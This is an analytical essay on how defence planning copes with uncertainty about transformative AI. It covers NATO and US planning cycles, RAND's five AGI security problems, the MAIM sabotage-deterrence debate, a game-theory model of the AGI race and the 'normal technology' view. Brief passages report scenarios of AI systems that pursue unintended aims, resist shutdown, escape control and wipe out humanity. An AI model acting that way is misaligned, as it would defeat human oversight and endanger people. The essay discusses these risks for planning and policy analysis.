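# Defence and security planning when the effects of transformative AI are unknown

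## What defence plans take for granted

Defence planning is how a government decides what armed forces it will need in future, and what it must buy, build, train and store to have them. In operational planning, by contrast, commanders work out how to use the forces that exist today. Two senior NATO officials, Lapsley and Vandier (2025), add in *Why NATO's Defence Planning Process will transform the Alliance* that defence planners consider a wider range of scenarios, and that their work is as much civilian as military because it commits a country's money, people and industry.

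Artificial intelligence (AI) matters to defence planning because the plans cover decades. A major weapon that a ministry starts to develop now may well still be in service in the 2050s, and nobody can confidently predict what AI will be able to do by then, or for whom.

### From threat to purchase

Defence planners usually begin with a threat assessment, which covers who might attack, with what, and how soon. They turn the assessment into scenarios, which are imagined wars or crises with a place, an enemy and a timetable. They use the scenarios to work out what forces the country needs, and then what it has to buy to equip them.

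Suppose analysts think a hostile neighbour could put six brigades on the border after thirty days of visible preparation. Planners write a scenario around that attack, test it in war games, and conclude that the country needs four brigades in position by day thirty. Two of the four can be reservists, since thirty days is long enough to call them up. The ministry equips two full-time brigades and two reserve ones, builds depots to match and signs contracts for ammunition. All of this spending now rests on the thirty-day estimate. If the neighbour needs only five days, the reserve brigades will arrive too late.

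NATO's members plan their defence together in a four-year cycle with five steps (NATO, 2025). The allies first agree political guidance on the number and size of operations the alliance should be able to conduct. NATO's two strategic commands then draw up a single list of the capabilities those operations would need, and the alliance divides the list among its members as targets. It helps them meet the targets and reviews their progress twice in each cycle. The process focuses on the short term (up to six years ahead) and the medium term (seven to nineteen years). The long term, twenty or more years ahead, is outside its focus.

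NATO defence ministers agreed the latest targets in June 2025. The top priorities, according to NATO, include air and missile defence, long-range weapons, logistics and large land formations, all of which a planner from the 1980s would recognise. Lapsley and Vandier expect the targets to shape national policy for two decades. They also say that allies used to build forces for a range of possible scenarios in several theatres, but now build mainly for the roles that NATO's operational plans assign to them. This makes the demand on each ally much more precise, but presumably also makes its forces more dependent on those plans being right. NATO does revise its requirements every four years, and still asks allies to keep some forces for the unexpected.

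The US Department of Defense plans its spending in a yearly cycle. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) lists four phases. Officials write guidance on priorities, each part of the department draws up a five-year spending plan, budget staff turn the first year of that plan into a request to Congress, and reviewers later check what the money achieved. The cycle typically begins more than two years before the year the department spends the money.

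The average time for the costliest American weapon programmes to deliver a capability has risen to over twelve years, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office. GAO expects the average to keep rising because several programmes have postponed intermediate milestones without moving their delivery dates. At the average pace, a programme that receives its first money in October 2029, at the start of fiscal year 2030, will deliver its weapon to the forces near the end of 2041. Officials will have begun work on that budget before October 2027, so a threat assessment from 2027 will have shaped a weapon that first appears fourteen years later and then serves for decades (about four for a missile submarine).

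The House Armed Services Committee's *Reforming Acquisition to Deliver for Our Warfighters* complains that by the time a new capability reaches the field, the threat has changed and the technology is out of date. The Pentagon has abolished its old system for validating military requirements, as Defense Daily's *DoD Axes JCIDS In New Memo Aimed At Accelerating Requirements Process* reported. That may shorten the wait before a programme starts, but it doesn't change the decades that equipment then spends in service.

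### Assumptions, AI and deep uncertainty

A strategic assumption is a belief about the world that must be true for a defence plan to work. The plan in the example above assumes thirty days of preparation. Most such assumptions are reasonable when planners adopt them, but problems arise when the world changes and the depots are not moved to match.

Transformative AI is AI that changes economies, science and military power on the scale of the industrial revolution, whether gradually or abruptly. This comparison goes back at least to a 2016 definition by the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) discuss his definition alongside three others in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*. To show the scale, they plot average world output and war-making capacity over some four thousand years. Both lines turn sharply upward at the industrial revolution,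 and no single technology since has moved them as much.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone favour the term "transformative AI" because it does not require a machine with human-level abilities. They also point out that a technology can transform one important area of life without transforming the rest. Nuclear weapons changed war and international relations without spreading through the economy as electricity did. Similarly, an AI system that could only find submarines would have little effect on the economy but would still ruin many defence plans.

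Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. In his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre uses the looser standard of human-level or superhuman intelligence across "a wide variety" of such tasks. Mitre works at RAND, an American research organisation with long ties to the Pentagon. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, he and his colleague Joel Predd concede that the threshold is "unknown, potentially unknowable". Congress used the term in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, in a section that sets up a Pentagon committee on advanced AI, but the definitions in the text, as reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), do not include it.

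Most of the uncertainty that planners deal with is ordinary risk. An air force does not know which of its aircraft will be out of action on a given day, but it has years of maintenance records, so it can estimate the proportion and buy enough spares. Everyone involved accepts the records and the method.

Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the probabilities of different outcomes, or on the model that would produce those probabilities. The definition in RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disagreement over how to value the outcomes. For example, there are no records from which to estimate whether AI will let a rival track missile submarines by 2040. One expert might extrapolate from progress in AI, another from the physics of sensors in seawater, and a third from how long navies take to absorb new equipment. Averaging their answers would produce a number,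 but it is hard to say what that number would measure. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that in such conditions methods built on prediction can undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

### Six assumptions

A main purpose of armed forces is deterrence, which means persuading a rival not to attack. Deterrence by denial persuades the rival that the attack would fail, because its missiles would not get through or the defender's brigades would hold the border. Deterrence by punishment persuades the rival that the harm from retaliation would outweigh any gain from the attack, even if the attack succeeded. Lapsley and Vandier describe NATO's aim as making an adversary doubt that it would prevail, which is deterrence by denial. The nuclear forces of the United States, Britain and France back this up, largely by threatening punishment.

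Six beliefs hold up a good part of this structure.

*Nuclear forces can survive a first strike.* The threat of nuclear retaliation deters an attack only if enough weapons would survive to carry it out. To preserve this ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, called second-strike capability, nuclear states hide submarines at sea, put missiles on mobile launchers and keep more warheads than a single strike would need. A president who trusts the submarines to survive also has time to find out whether a radar warning is real before responding.

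*Weapons of mass destruction need a state or a large skilled team.* Governments rely on this assumption when they try to stop nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from spreading. Export controls and inspections work best when the suspects are few and need conspicuous equipment. Deterrence by punishment relies on the same assumption, because a small group may not have territory or leaders to threaten, as a state does.

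*Serious cyber attacks need scarce experts.* If only a few groups can break into a well-defended network, defenders can study those groups and guard the most important systems first. They can also expect an enemy to ration its best people and tools. NATO's reinforcement plans depend on this assumption more than they may appear to, because the troops would travel on civilian railways and through civilian ports. Lapsley and Vandier already expect cyber attacks on that transport system, perhaps before any war begins. A plan that could survive attacks on a few ports may still fail if every port is shut down in the same week.

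Defence plans assume that people decide when to kill. Chains of command, rules of engagement and military law all presuppose a person who gave the order and can answer for it. Crisis plans make the same assumption less obviously. They leave room for a political leader to stop the fighting, which works only if the fighting is slow enough for people to follow. The assumption already has exceptions, such as ship defences that can fire on incoming missiles automatically. In the 2026 defence act, Congress asked for guardrails to keep "appropriate human decision making" in the military use of advanced AI, but only "to the extent practical".

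*Victims can tell who attacked them.* For most of military history attackers were usually easy to identify, because armies wear uniforms and missiles can be traced. Every option for retaliation in a defence plan, from sanctions to nuclear strikes, requires knowing who the attacker is, and the members of an alliance have to agree on the answer. This assumption is probably the weakest of the six today, at least in cyberspace, where identifying an attacker can take months and still leave room for denial.

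*Warning comes early enough to respond.* Command posts depend on minutes of warning when missiles are in flight, reserve forces on weeks when troops are massing, and procurement on years when a rival is testing a new kind of weapon. The margin for procurement already looks thin. Lapsley and Vandier report that Russia brings new capabilities to the battlefield in cycles as short as twelve weeks, while the average major American programme takes more than twelve years.

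The six assumptions also depend on one another. For instance, if a small group could make a biological weapon, the state it attacked might have no warning, and might be unable to retaliate because it never learned who was responsible, even if its submarines were safe at sea.

### RAND's five problems

In February 2025 Mitre and Predd published a list of five problems that AGI would pose for national security, and Mitre presented it to the Senate the following month. He opened by asking the senators what the government would do if, in the next few years, a leading AI company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top one per cent of humans.

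The first problem is the *wonder weapon*, a sudden capability that gives a decisive advantage to whoever gets it first. Mitre's example is a cyber attack so thorough that the victim cannot strike back by cyber means. That falls short of disarming a nuclear power, and the claim that a wonder weapon could do so would need a separate argument.

*Systemic shifts* are slower and broader. AI might favour searching over hiding, large numbers of weapons over precise ones, or dispersed command over central command, and so change which states are strong. Mitre cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz to argue that being able to adopt a new technology has mattered more than inventing it first. Black (2026) likewise argues in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* that AI's effect on the military balance will depend on organisation, culture and doctrine as well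 as technology.

Mitre next discusses *empowered nonexperts*, people whom an AI system coaches through making a dangerous weapon. He says that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building one. But he adds that advances in related fields are making the practical part easier, and that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks rather than only answer questions) might do some of the work.

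*Artificial entities* are AI systems autonomous enough to count as actors in their own right. Such a system might pursue aims that its makers did not intend and, in the extreme case, resist being switched off. The last problem, *instability*, does not require AGI to exist. If governments believe that a rival is close to a decisive lead, they may build up arms or strike first, even if they are wrong.

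Mitre does not tie the five problems to particular planning assumptions, but the main connections are fairly easy to draw.

| Problem | Assumptions it threatens | How |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | Nuclear survival; early warning | A sudden lead might disable retaliation before the victim sees it coming |
| Systemic shifts | Nuclear survival; human decisions to kill; early warning | Better searching exposes hidden forces; faster combat leaves less time for people to decide or respond |
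| Empowered nonexperts | Weapons of mass destruction need a state or large team; cyber attacks need experts; attribution | Many more people could attack, and most would be unknown to intelligence agencies |
| Artificial entities | Human decisions to kill; attribution | An attack might have no human author and no government behind it |
| Instability | Early warning | Fear of a rival's lead shortens the time leaders think they have |

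### Three views

People who take these problems seriously still disagree about how fast the assumptions might fail and what a ministry should do in the meantime.

The discontinuity view is that AI will abruptly overturn the military balance. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, expects AI to exceed human cognitive ability within a decade and, when it does, to disrupt strategic thought immediately and completely.

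The gradual view is that AI will change defence over decades, as fast as budgets, training and doctrine allow institutions to adopt it. People who hold this view consider the more alarming scenarios speculative.

The hedging view is that planners should choose measures that would work in several possible AI futures, because they cannot know which one they will get. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue along these lines in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should make avoiding strategic disaster its first priority, whatever course AGI takes.

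## The case that AI will overturn the military balance

The discontinuity view took its current form in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024. In excerpts reprinted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), he calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He also expects superintelligence, usually defined as AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, to leave older militaries "hopelessly outclassed" within years. Zweibelson borrows Aschenbrenner's comparison of the jump from today's AI to superintelligence with the jump from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb. The atomic bomb of 1945 did the work of a fleet of bombers, and the hydrogen bomb, seven years later, had more power than all the bombs dropped in the Second World War.

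Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025) turned the same idea into a month-by-month scenario in *AI 2027*, in which a fictional American company automates its own research while Chinese spies steal one of its models. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) asked what governments should do about it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

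All three works rely on roughly the same chain of four steps, and the conclusion needs every one of them.

### From automated research to military dominance

The chain begins with AI that does AI research, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "intelligence recursion" when it runs with no human researchers. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at a hundred times human speed, which on paper would equal the labour of a million researchers. Their argument holds with only a tenfold speed-up overall, enough to fit a decade of AI progress into one year, so it leaves a lot of room for bottlenecks such as computing power. According to Amadori and colleagues, people who hold this view also expect AI to ease the bottlenecks by designing better chips. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that AI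 coding agents may already be an early stage of the process.

In the second step, the same machines are used for military research. The candidate weapons include a single cyber attack that wrecks a country's infrastructure, sensors that find submarines, and near-perfect missile defence. But in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) put less weight on any particular weapon than on how fast the leading state could develop and field one after another.

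The third step in the argument is that a small lead in AI would have a large military effect. Suppose one country starts its recursion six months before its rival, and each then advances at ten times the old pace. When the rival starts, the leader is ahead by five years of ordinary progress. But the rival will reach the leader's current position in another six months, so the leader has only about that long to turn its scientific lead into weapons its forces can use, which is very little time for any defence ministry. Proponents usually answer that the leader would use its first advantage to cripple the rival's AI programme, and the rival would then never catch up. A rival with fewer chips might also advance more slowly, although it would fall less far behind if it could steal the leader's models.

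The last step is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival and keep that position. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish this from what they call subnuclear dominance, in which a state can coerce its rivals but still has to fear their nuclear weapons. What they call a "strategic monopoly" would remove that fear. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, adds that a state could be sure of winning and still suffer heavy losses, such as the destruction of some of its cities if a few enemy warheads survived.

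The three works differ on whether anyone would stay in control. Amadori and colleagues point out that the case for winning the race assumes the winner can control what it builds. Hendrycks and colleagues think losing control is "highly likely and the default" if people launch a full-speed recursion with today's safeguards. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the AI escapes control and wipes out humanity, and in the other, a small group of Americans keeps control of it.

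They also disagree about policy. Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to get clearly ahead and then offer China a deal. China would accept limits on the technology's spread in return for a share of its benefits and a promise of non-interference. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this kind of plan dangerous because a national crash programme to build superintelligence would be visible from space and easy to attack, and they see no reason why China would wait for it to finish.

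### Why a rival might attack first

A state launches a preventive attack because it expects to be in a much worse position later. With AI, the fear is that a rival with a decisive strategic advantage would threaten the state's survival, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls "trampling". A government that seriously expects this might accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent it.

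The idea of a preventive strike has Cold War precedents. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials in the early 1960s seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack happened. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) suggests that a capability gap of several months might be enough to prompt strikes on a rival's AI infrastructure, and that nobody knows how much such strikes would escalate a conflict.

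Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would launch a preventive attack on a rival's AI programme. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyber attacks might not destroy the programme, and the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either one starting a war over an activity that looks harmless from outside. But the United States ran a real risk of nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. They think a preventive attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also worry about Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

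Patell and Guest list three things the attacker would need to believe: that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use it for trampling. The attacker would presumably also need some confidence that the attack would work. Because an adversary is likely to be unsure about each of these, Patell and Guest think the United States could lower the risk of attack considerably by demonstrating restraint, for instance by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern its AI systems.

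A promise that binds a country today may mean little once AI has made that country far more powerful, and the officials who made the promise may have left or changed their minds by then.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues base their strategy on the same fear. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), no major power tries to dominate the world through AI because each knows its rivals would sabotage the attempt. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear rivals deter each other by threatening retaliation.

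A government would sabotage a rival project in stages, beginning with spying. It might then use insiders or hackers to secretly spoil the training of a model, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling systems or power supply of datacentres, then threaten to bomb the datacentres themselves, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

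Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this is already the default situation, because AI projects are easy to damage. No defence can protect an above-ground datacentre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion, and insiders and hackers could still get in.

They want governments to preserve this vulnerability on purpose. Their model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each would stay exposed to the other's retaliation. The equivalent for AI would be an understanding not to fortify datacentres. They also say governments should agree on the stages of escalation, put datacentres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

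Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats the whole idea as hype about military AI. Other critics have examined the mechanism in more detail, and Hendrycks and Khoja have replied to many of them.

Sabotage can work only if the rival recognises the danger in time. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies this assumption in an earlier proposal to enforce a ban on advanced AI with air strikes. Both that proposal and MAIM require a level of progress that outsiders can detect and at which an attack would still prevent superintelligence. As Rendall and colleagues say, AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Delaney notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese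 intelligence might therefore monitor the right sites without recognising the danger.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that intelligence agencies need little encouragement to spy on rival AI projects, and that security at most AI companies is lax. They add that poor visibility into rival projects would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is a fair reply to the charge that MAIM makes matters worse, but it doesn't show that the sabotage would come in time.

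It is also unclear what would trigger an attack on a rival's AI project. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while an AI project has no such moment. Delaney adds that a country could enlarge its training runs gradually and never give its rival an obvious reason to act. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion itself as the line. But AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether red lines for autonomous research could work. One said that as a red line becomes more concrete, it has less to do with the danger behind it.

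Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a vague line can deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyber attack, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. The comparison has limits, because everyone would notice a national blackout within minutes, whereas the share of research that a company hands over to machines may rise gradually and out of public view. David Abecassis of MIRI has argued that a recursion could also be over in days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have it taking months to years.

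Sabotage also requires a target, and today the most advanced AI depends on a few enormous datacentres. Delaney suggests that a country could eventually make sabotage much harder by spreading its training over many sites or moving it underground, although doing so would be slow and expensive, which might let the rival catch up. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that if projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, which they call dangerously unstable.

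An agreement not to fortify datacentres is supposed to prevent this, but it is in tension with the advice in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments guard their AI models closely so that terrorists can't steal them. In principle a company could keep terrorists out while remaining vulnerable to Chinese intelligence agencies, but it's hard to imagine a government asking for that in public.

Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI programme could also lead to escalation. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, observe that a country loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up or carries on and suffers sabotage. If the two outcomes are about equally bad, the threat gives a country little reason to stop. To make the threat effective, the attacker would have to add some further punishment, which would bring the two sides closer to war.

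Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. The threat would still force the other side to spend heavily on protection, and it might steer researchers away from the most dangerous methods. *Superintelligence Strategy* makes the stronger claim that no power would dare to make an outright bid for monopoly. Hendrycks and Khoja do add that, in practice, they don't expect a state to press on regardless of the response they describe.

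Delaney, who co-wrote one of the early critiques, has since put rough numbers on the argument. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance of all three happening. The inputs are one person's judgement, though he has taken both sides of the debate seriously. The result is too low for planners to rely on, but high enough that they should take it into account.

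### RAND's model of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a simple game theory model to explain why governments might race even though the dangers are widely shared. Two countries each choose, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one country develops AGI first and receives a payoff A. The other adopts the technology later and receives a smaller payoff B.

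If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both face an extra danger, c, from risks such as loss of control, misuse or a war between great powers.

A country's expected payoff then depends on both choices.

| | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
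|---|---|---|
| **Own pace: baseline** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Own pace: accelerated** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Suppose first that the rival stays at baseline. Accelerating pays if (1 − x)A + xB − c is greater than 0.5A + 0.5B. Collecting the terms gives

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country gains by jumping ahead (its extra chance of being first multiplied by the value of being first), and the right side is the added danger.

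If the rival accelerates, the danger is present whatever the country does, so c appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Accelerating is then the better choice if (0.5 − x)(A − B) > 0, which is true whenever x is below a half and A is larger than B. A country that expects its rival to accelerate should therefore accelerate too, however large the danger.

When the first inequality holds, acceleration is the dominant choice, meaning it is better whatever the rival does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides accelerate and each ends up worse off by c than if both had held back.

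In an invented example, A is 100, B is 20, x is 0.2 and c is 15. The gain from jumping ahead is then 0.3 × 80 = 24, which is more than c.

| | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Own pace: baseline** | 60 | 21 |
| **Own pace: accelerated** | 69 | 45 |

A country that accelerates gets 69 instead of 60 if its rival is cautious, and 45 instead of 21 if its rival also accelerates. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 45 each, when they could have had 60 each by being cautious.

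If c rises to 30, jumping ahead of a cautious rival gives only 54, so two cautious countries have no reason to accelerate. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country that holds back against a fast rival gets 6 instead of 30. With these numbers, caution is the better choice only for a country that is more than 80 per cent sure its rival will be cautious too. (In general, the threshold is the gain from jumping ahead divided by c, here 24 divided by 30.) Even if both sides agree that the danger is great, each needs a way to check on the other, so Abraham and colleagues strongly emphasise verification.

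They also let the race run over many rounds, with some chance of AGI in each. Countries now earn ordinary returns from AI along the way, and those returns may favour the cautious pace. Cooperation gets harder as AGI seems to get closer. With the first set of numbers and c at 15, for mutual caution to hold, the cautious pace needs to earn only 1 more per round than jumping ahead if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, but 9 more if the chance is 50 per cent.

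The shared danger is what separates this race from a nuclear standoff. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the comparison with a formula for the smallest prize that would justify a nuclear first strike:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage if it doesn't, and I is the cost of mounting it. With I at 10 and D at 1,000, a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success is worthwhile if the value of the prize exceeds about 122. At a 10 per cent chance, the value has to exceed 9,100. So a more destructive war, or a safer retaliatory force, makes a first strike less attractive. That model of the AGI race has no such deterrent. The country that comes second has nothing to retaliate with, and it suffers the ruin anyway if the winner loses control.

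The RAND model guarantees one winner, which limits how far a planner can trust it. It leaves out the possibilities that nobody builds AGI or that both countries build it at about the same time. Delaney suspects that if China stayed nearly level with the United States, neither side could dominate the other. In the model, A and B would then be close together, and the reason to race would shrink.

The model also treats the two countries as identical and assumes that they agree on all the numbers, which seems unlikely. Suppose one government puts c at 15 and the other at 30. The first will accelerate, and the second, knowing this, will accelerate too, so one government that plays down the danger is enough to start the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is more hopeful, because it finds signs that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, which could put a moratorium on superintelligence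 in each country's own interest. It cites a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, though public opinion in one country does little to bring about an agreement between two.

Sabotage isn't in the RAND model either, but it's easy to add. If the threat of an attack makes racing less likely to succeed, x goes up. At an x of 0.4, the gain from jumping ahead falls from 24 to 8, which is below the original danger of 15, so acceleration is no longer dominant. This is probably the strongest argument for MAIM, but it holds only if the rival believes the threat and the threat doesn't add to c by making war more likely.

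### The weakest link

The step from a large lead in AI to a decisive strategic advantage is the hardest to believe. The leader would have to be confident of stopping almost all of its rival's nuclear weapons at the first attempt. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could do this. A rival can keep its nuclear command systems off outside networks, and a scheme to jam missile launchers with tiny drones would probably miss enough of them to leave the rival with dozens of warheads. The political scientist James Fearon argues, in a chapter that Rendall and colleagues cite, that a rival could defeat such schemes with countermeasures that superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Patell and Guest call the necessary capabilities speculative.

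Defenders of the view reply that critics consider each weapon separately, when a superintelligence would quickly produce many, including some that nobody has yet imagined. Aschenbrenner suggests that robot factories could turn out thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. But those factories would have to be built first, and the leader in the example above had six months. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues discuss, the political theorists Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh go further and compare a superintelligence to a god. On that view, people who try to work out whether it could disarm a nuclear power are like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. That may be right, but the same argument would support any claim about what a superintelligence could do, so it isn't evidence that one could disarm a nuclear power.

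Their better reply is about fear. Hendrycks and Khoja say that states cannot base their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about automated research. Patell and Guest, who are much more doubtful about decisive advantage, agree that a rival might start a war merely because it believed in one. A defence ministry can accept this without accepting the rest of the argument. It would then have to prepare for a crisis over datacentres, even if it expected its rivals' submarines and missiles to keep deterring it as they do now.

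## The case that change will be gradual and the scenarios speculative

People who hold the gradual view can accept that AI research may speed up enormously, but they doubt that armed forces, or anyone else, could absorb the results as quickly. The fullest statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and they expect AI to transform economies, but over decades.

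### Why adoption is slow

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products for particular jobs, and adoption is the decision to use them. Diffusion, the spread of that use through society, may also require firms to reorganise and governments to change the law. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a laboratory breakthrough may do little to accelerate the later stages.

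Adoption tends to be slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly repeating a diagnosis a doctor had already made. A tool for finding enemy missile launchers could have a similar flaw if its makers tested it on records of past searches, and they might not discover the flaw until a war.

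Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades to develop, while AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself superhuman chess in hours. AlphaZero could lose to itself any number of times without harming anyone, but a car has to learn on roads where its errors can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor think most important uses of AI are more like driving than chess.

Adoption can be slow even where nobody is in danger. Nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had done little for American productivity. Factory owners gained much only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI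 as normal technology* (2025), they add that nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, under 1 per cent of its users chose them on any given day. These figures are old by the standards of AI, but the argument rests more on the history of earlier technologies.

One objection is that AI might get round these limits by itself. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* side, disputes both the slow diffusion and the strict speed limits. *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that an AI would pick up general skills while becoming superhuman at programming, and would then need much less real-world practice to master other work. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that many of the limits lie outside the AI system, which would still have to wait for drug trials and regulators, and for organisations to share unwritten knowledge. They acknowledge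 that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI learns to improve itself.

### Aircraft carriers and adoption capacity

Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics, so a defence ministry can't simply adopt their conclusion.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz, whom Mitre cited to the Senate, offers a military version of the argument. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Diffusion of Military Power* summarises the adoption-capacity theory from his 2010 book. To adopt a military innovation, a state needs both the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates.

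Who gains from a military innovation depends largely on how much money and reorganisation it requires. If it is expensive but fits easily into existing forces, other rich states can copy it and the inventor's lead soon shrinks. If it requires armed forces to reorganise, a rich state may fail to adopt it and fall behind a more flexible one.

Adopting the aircraft carrier took both money and reorganisation. Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS Argus, in 1918. But the Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft for most of the next two decades, and few senior naval officers had flown. The United States and Japan kept naval aircraft under their navies, and from 1926 American law required the captain of a carrier to be an aviator. Both navies also had to train pilots to land at sea and deck crews to launch dozens of aircraft in quick succession, and to persuade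 admirals that battleships might become escorts for carriers. Japan sent six carriers to attack Pearl Harbor in December 1941, 23 years after Argus entered service.

Al Jundi's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of Horowitz's book, discusses the Soviet Navy during the Cold War. The navy had money, and experts who had learned from Germany's experience, but it never built a carrier comparable to the American ones, partly because of organisational problems.

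Even when a military innovation takes decades to adopt, a country that adopts it more slowly than its rival can be defeated suddenly. Twenty-four years passed between the Argus and the Battle of Midway, which carriers decided, and it is reassuring that everyone could watch the ships being built. But navies that had planned around battleships discovered their mistake in only the six months between Pearl Harbor and Midway. France had a similar experience with tanks in 1940. It had roughly as many as Germany, and many of them had thicker armour, but it lost in six weeks to an army that had learned to use tanks together with radios and aircraft.

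Many people who have worked in defence agree that adopting AI matters most. The national security leaders whom Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI interviewed for *AI and International Security* (2026) often called adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, compared a military that can't assimilate AI to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Paul Scharre, who writes on military AI, told Luisa Rodriguez that the United States and China are in an "adoption competition" more than an arms race, since AI accounts for only about 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget.

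Still, the argument has at least two gaps. In peacetime, regulators and lawsuits discourage hospitals from using an unreliable tool, but a country that is losing a war has much less reason to wait. Russia's twelve-week cycles of battlefield innovation suggest that militaries can adopt some kinds of technology quickly.

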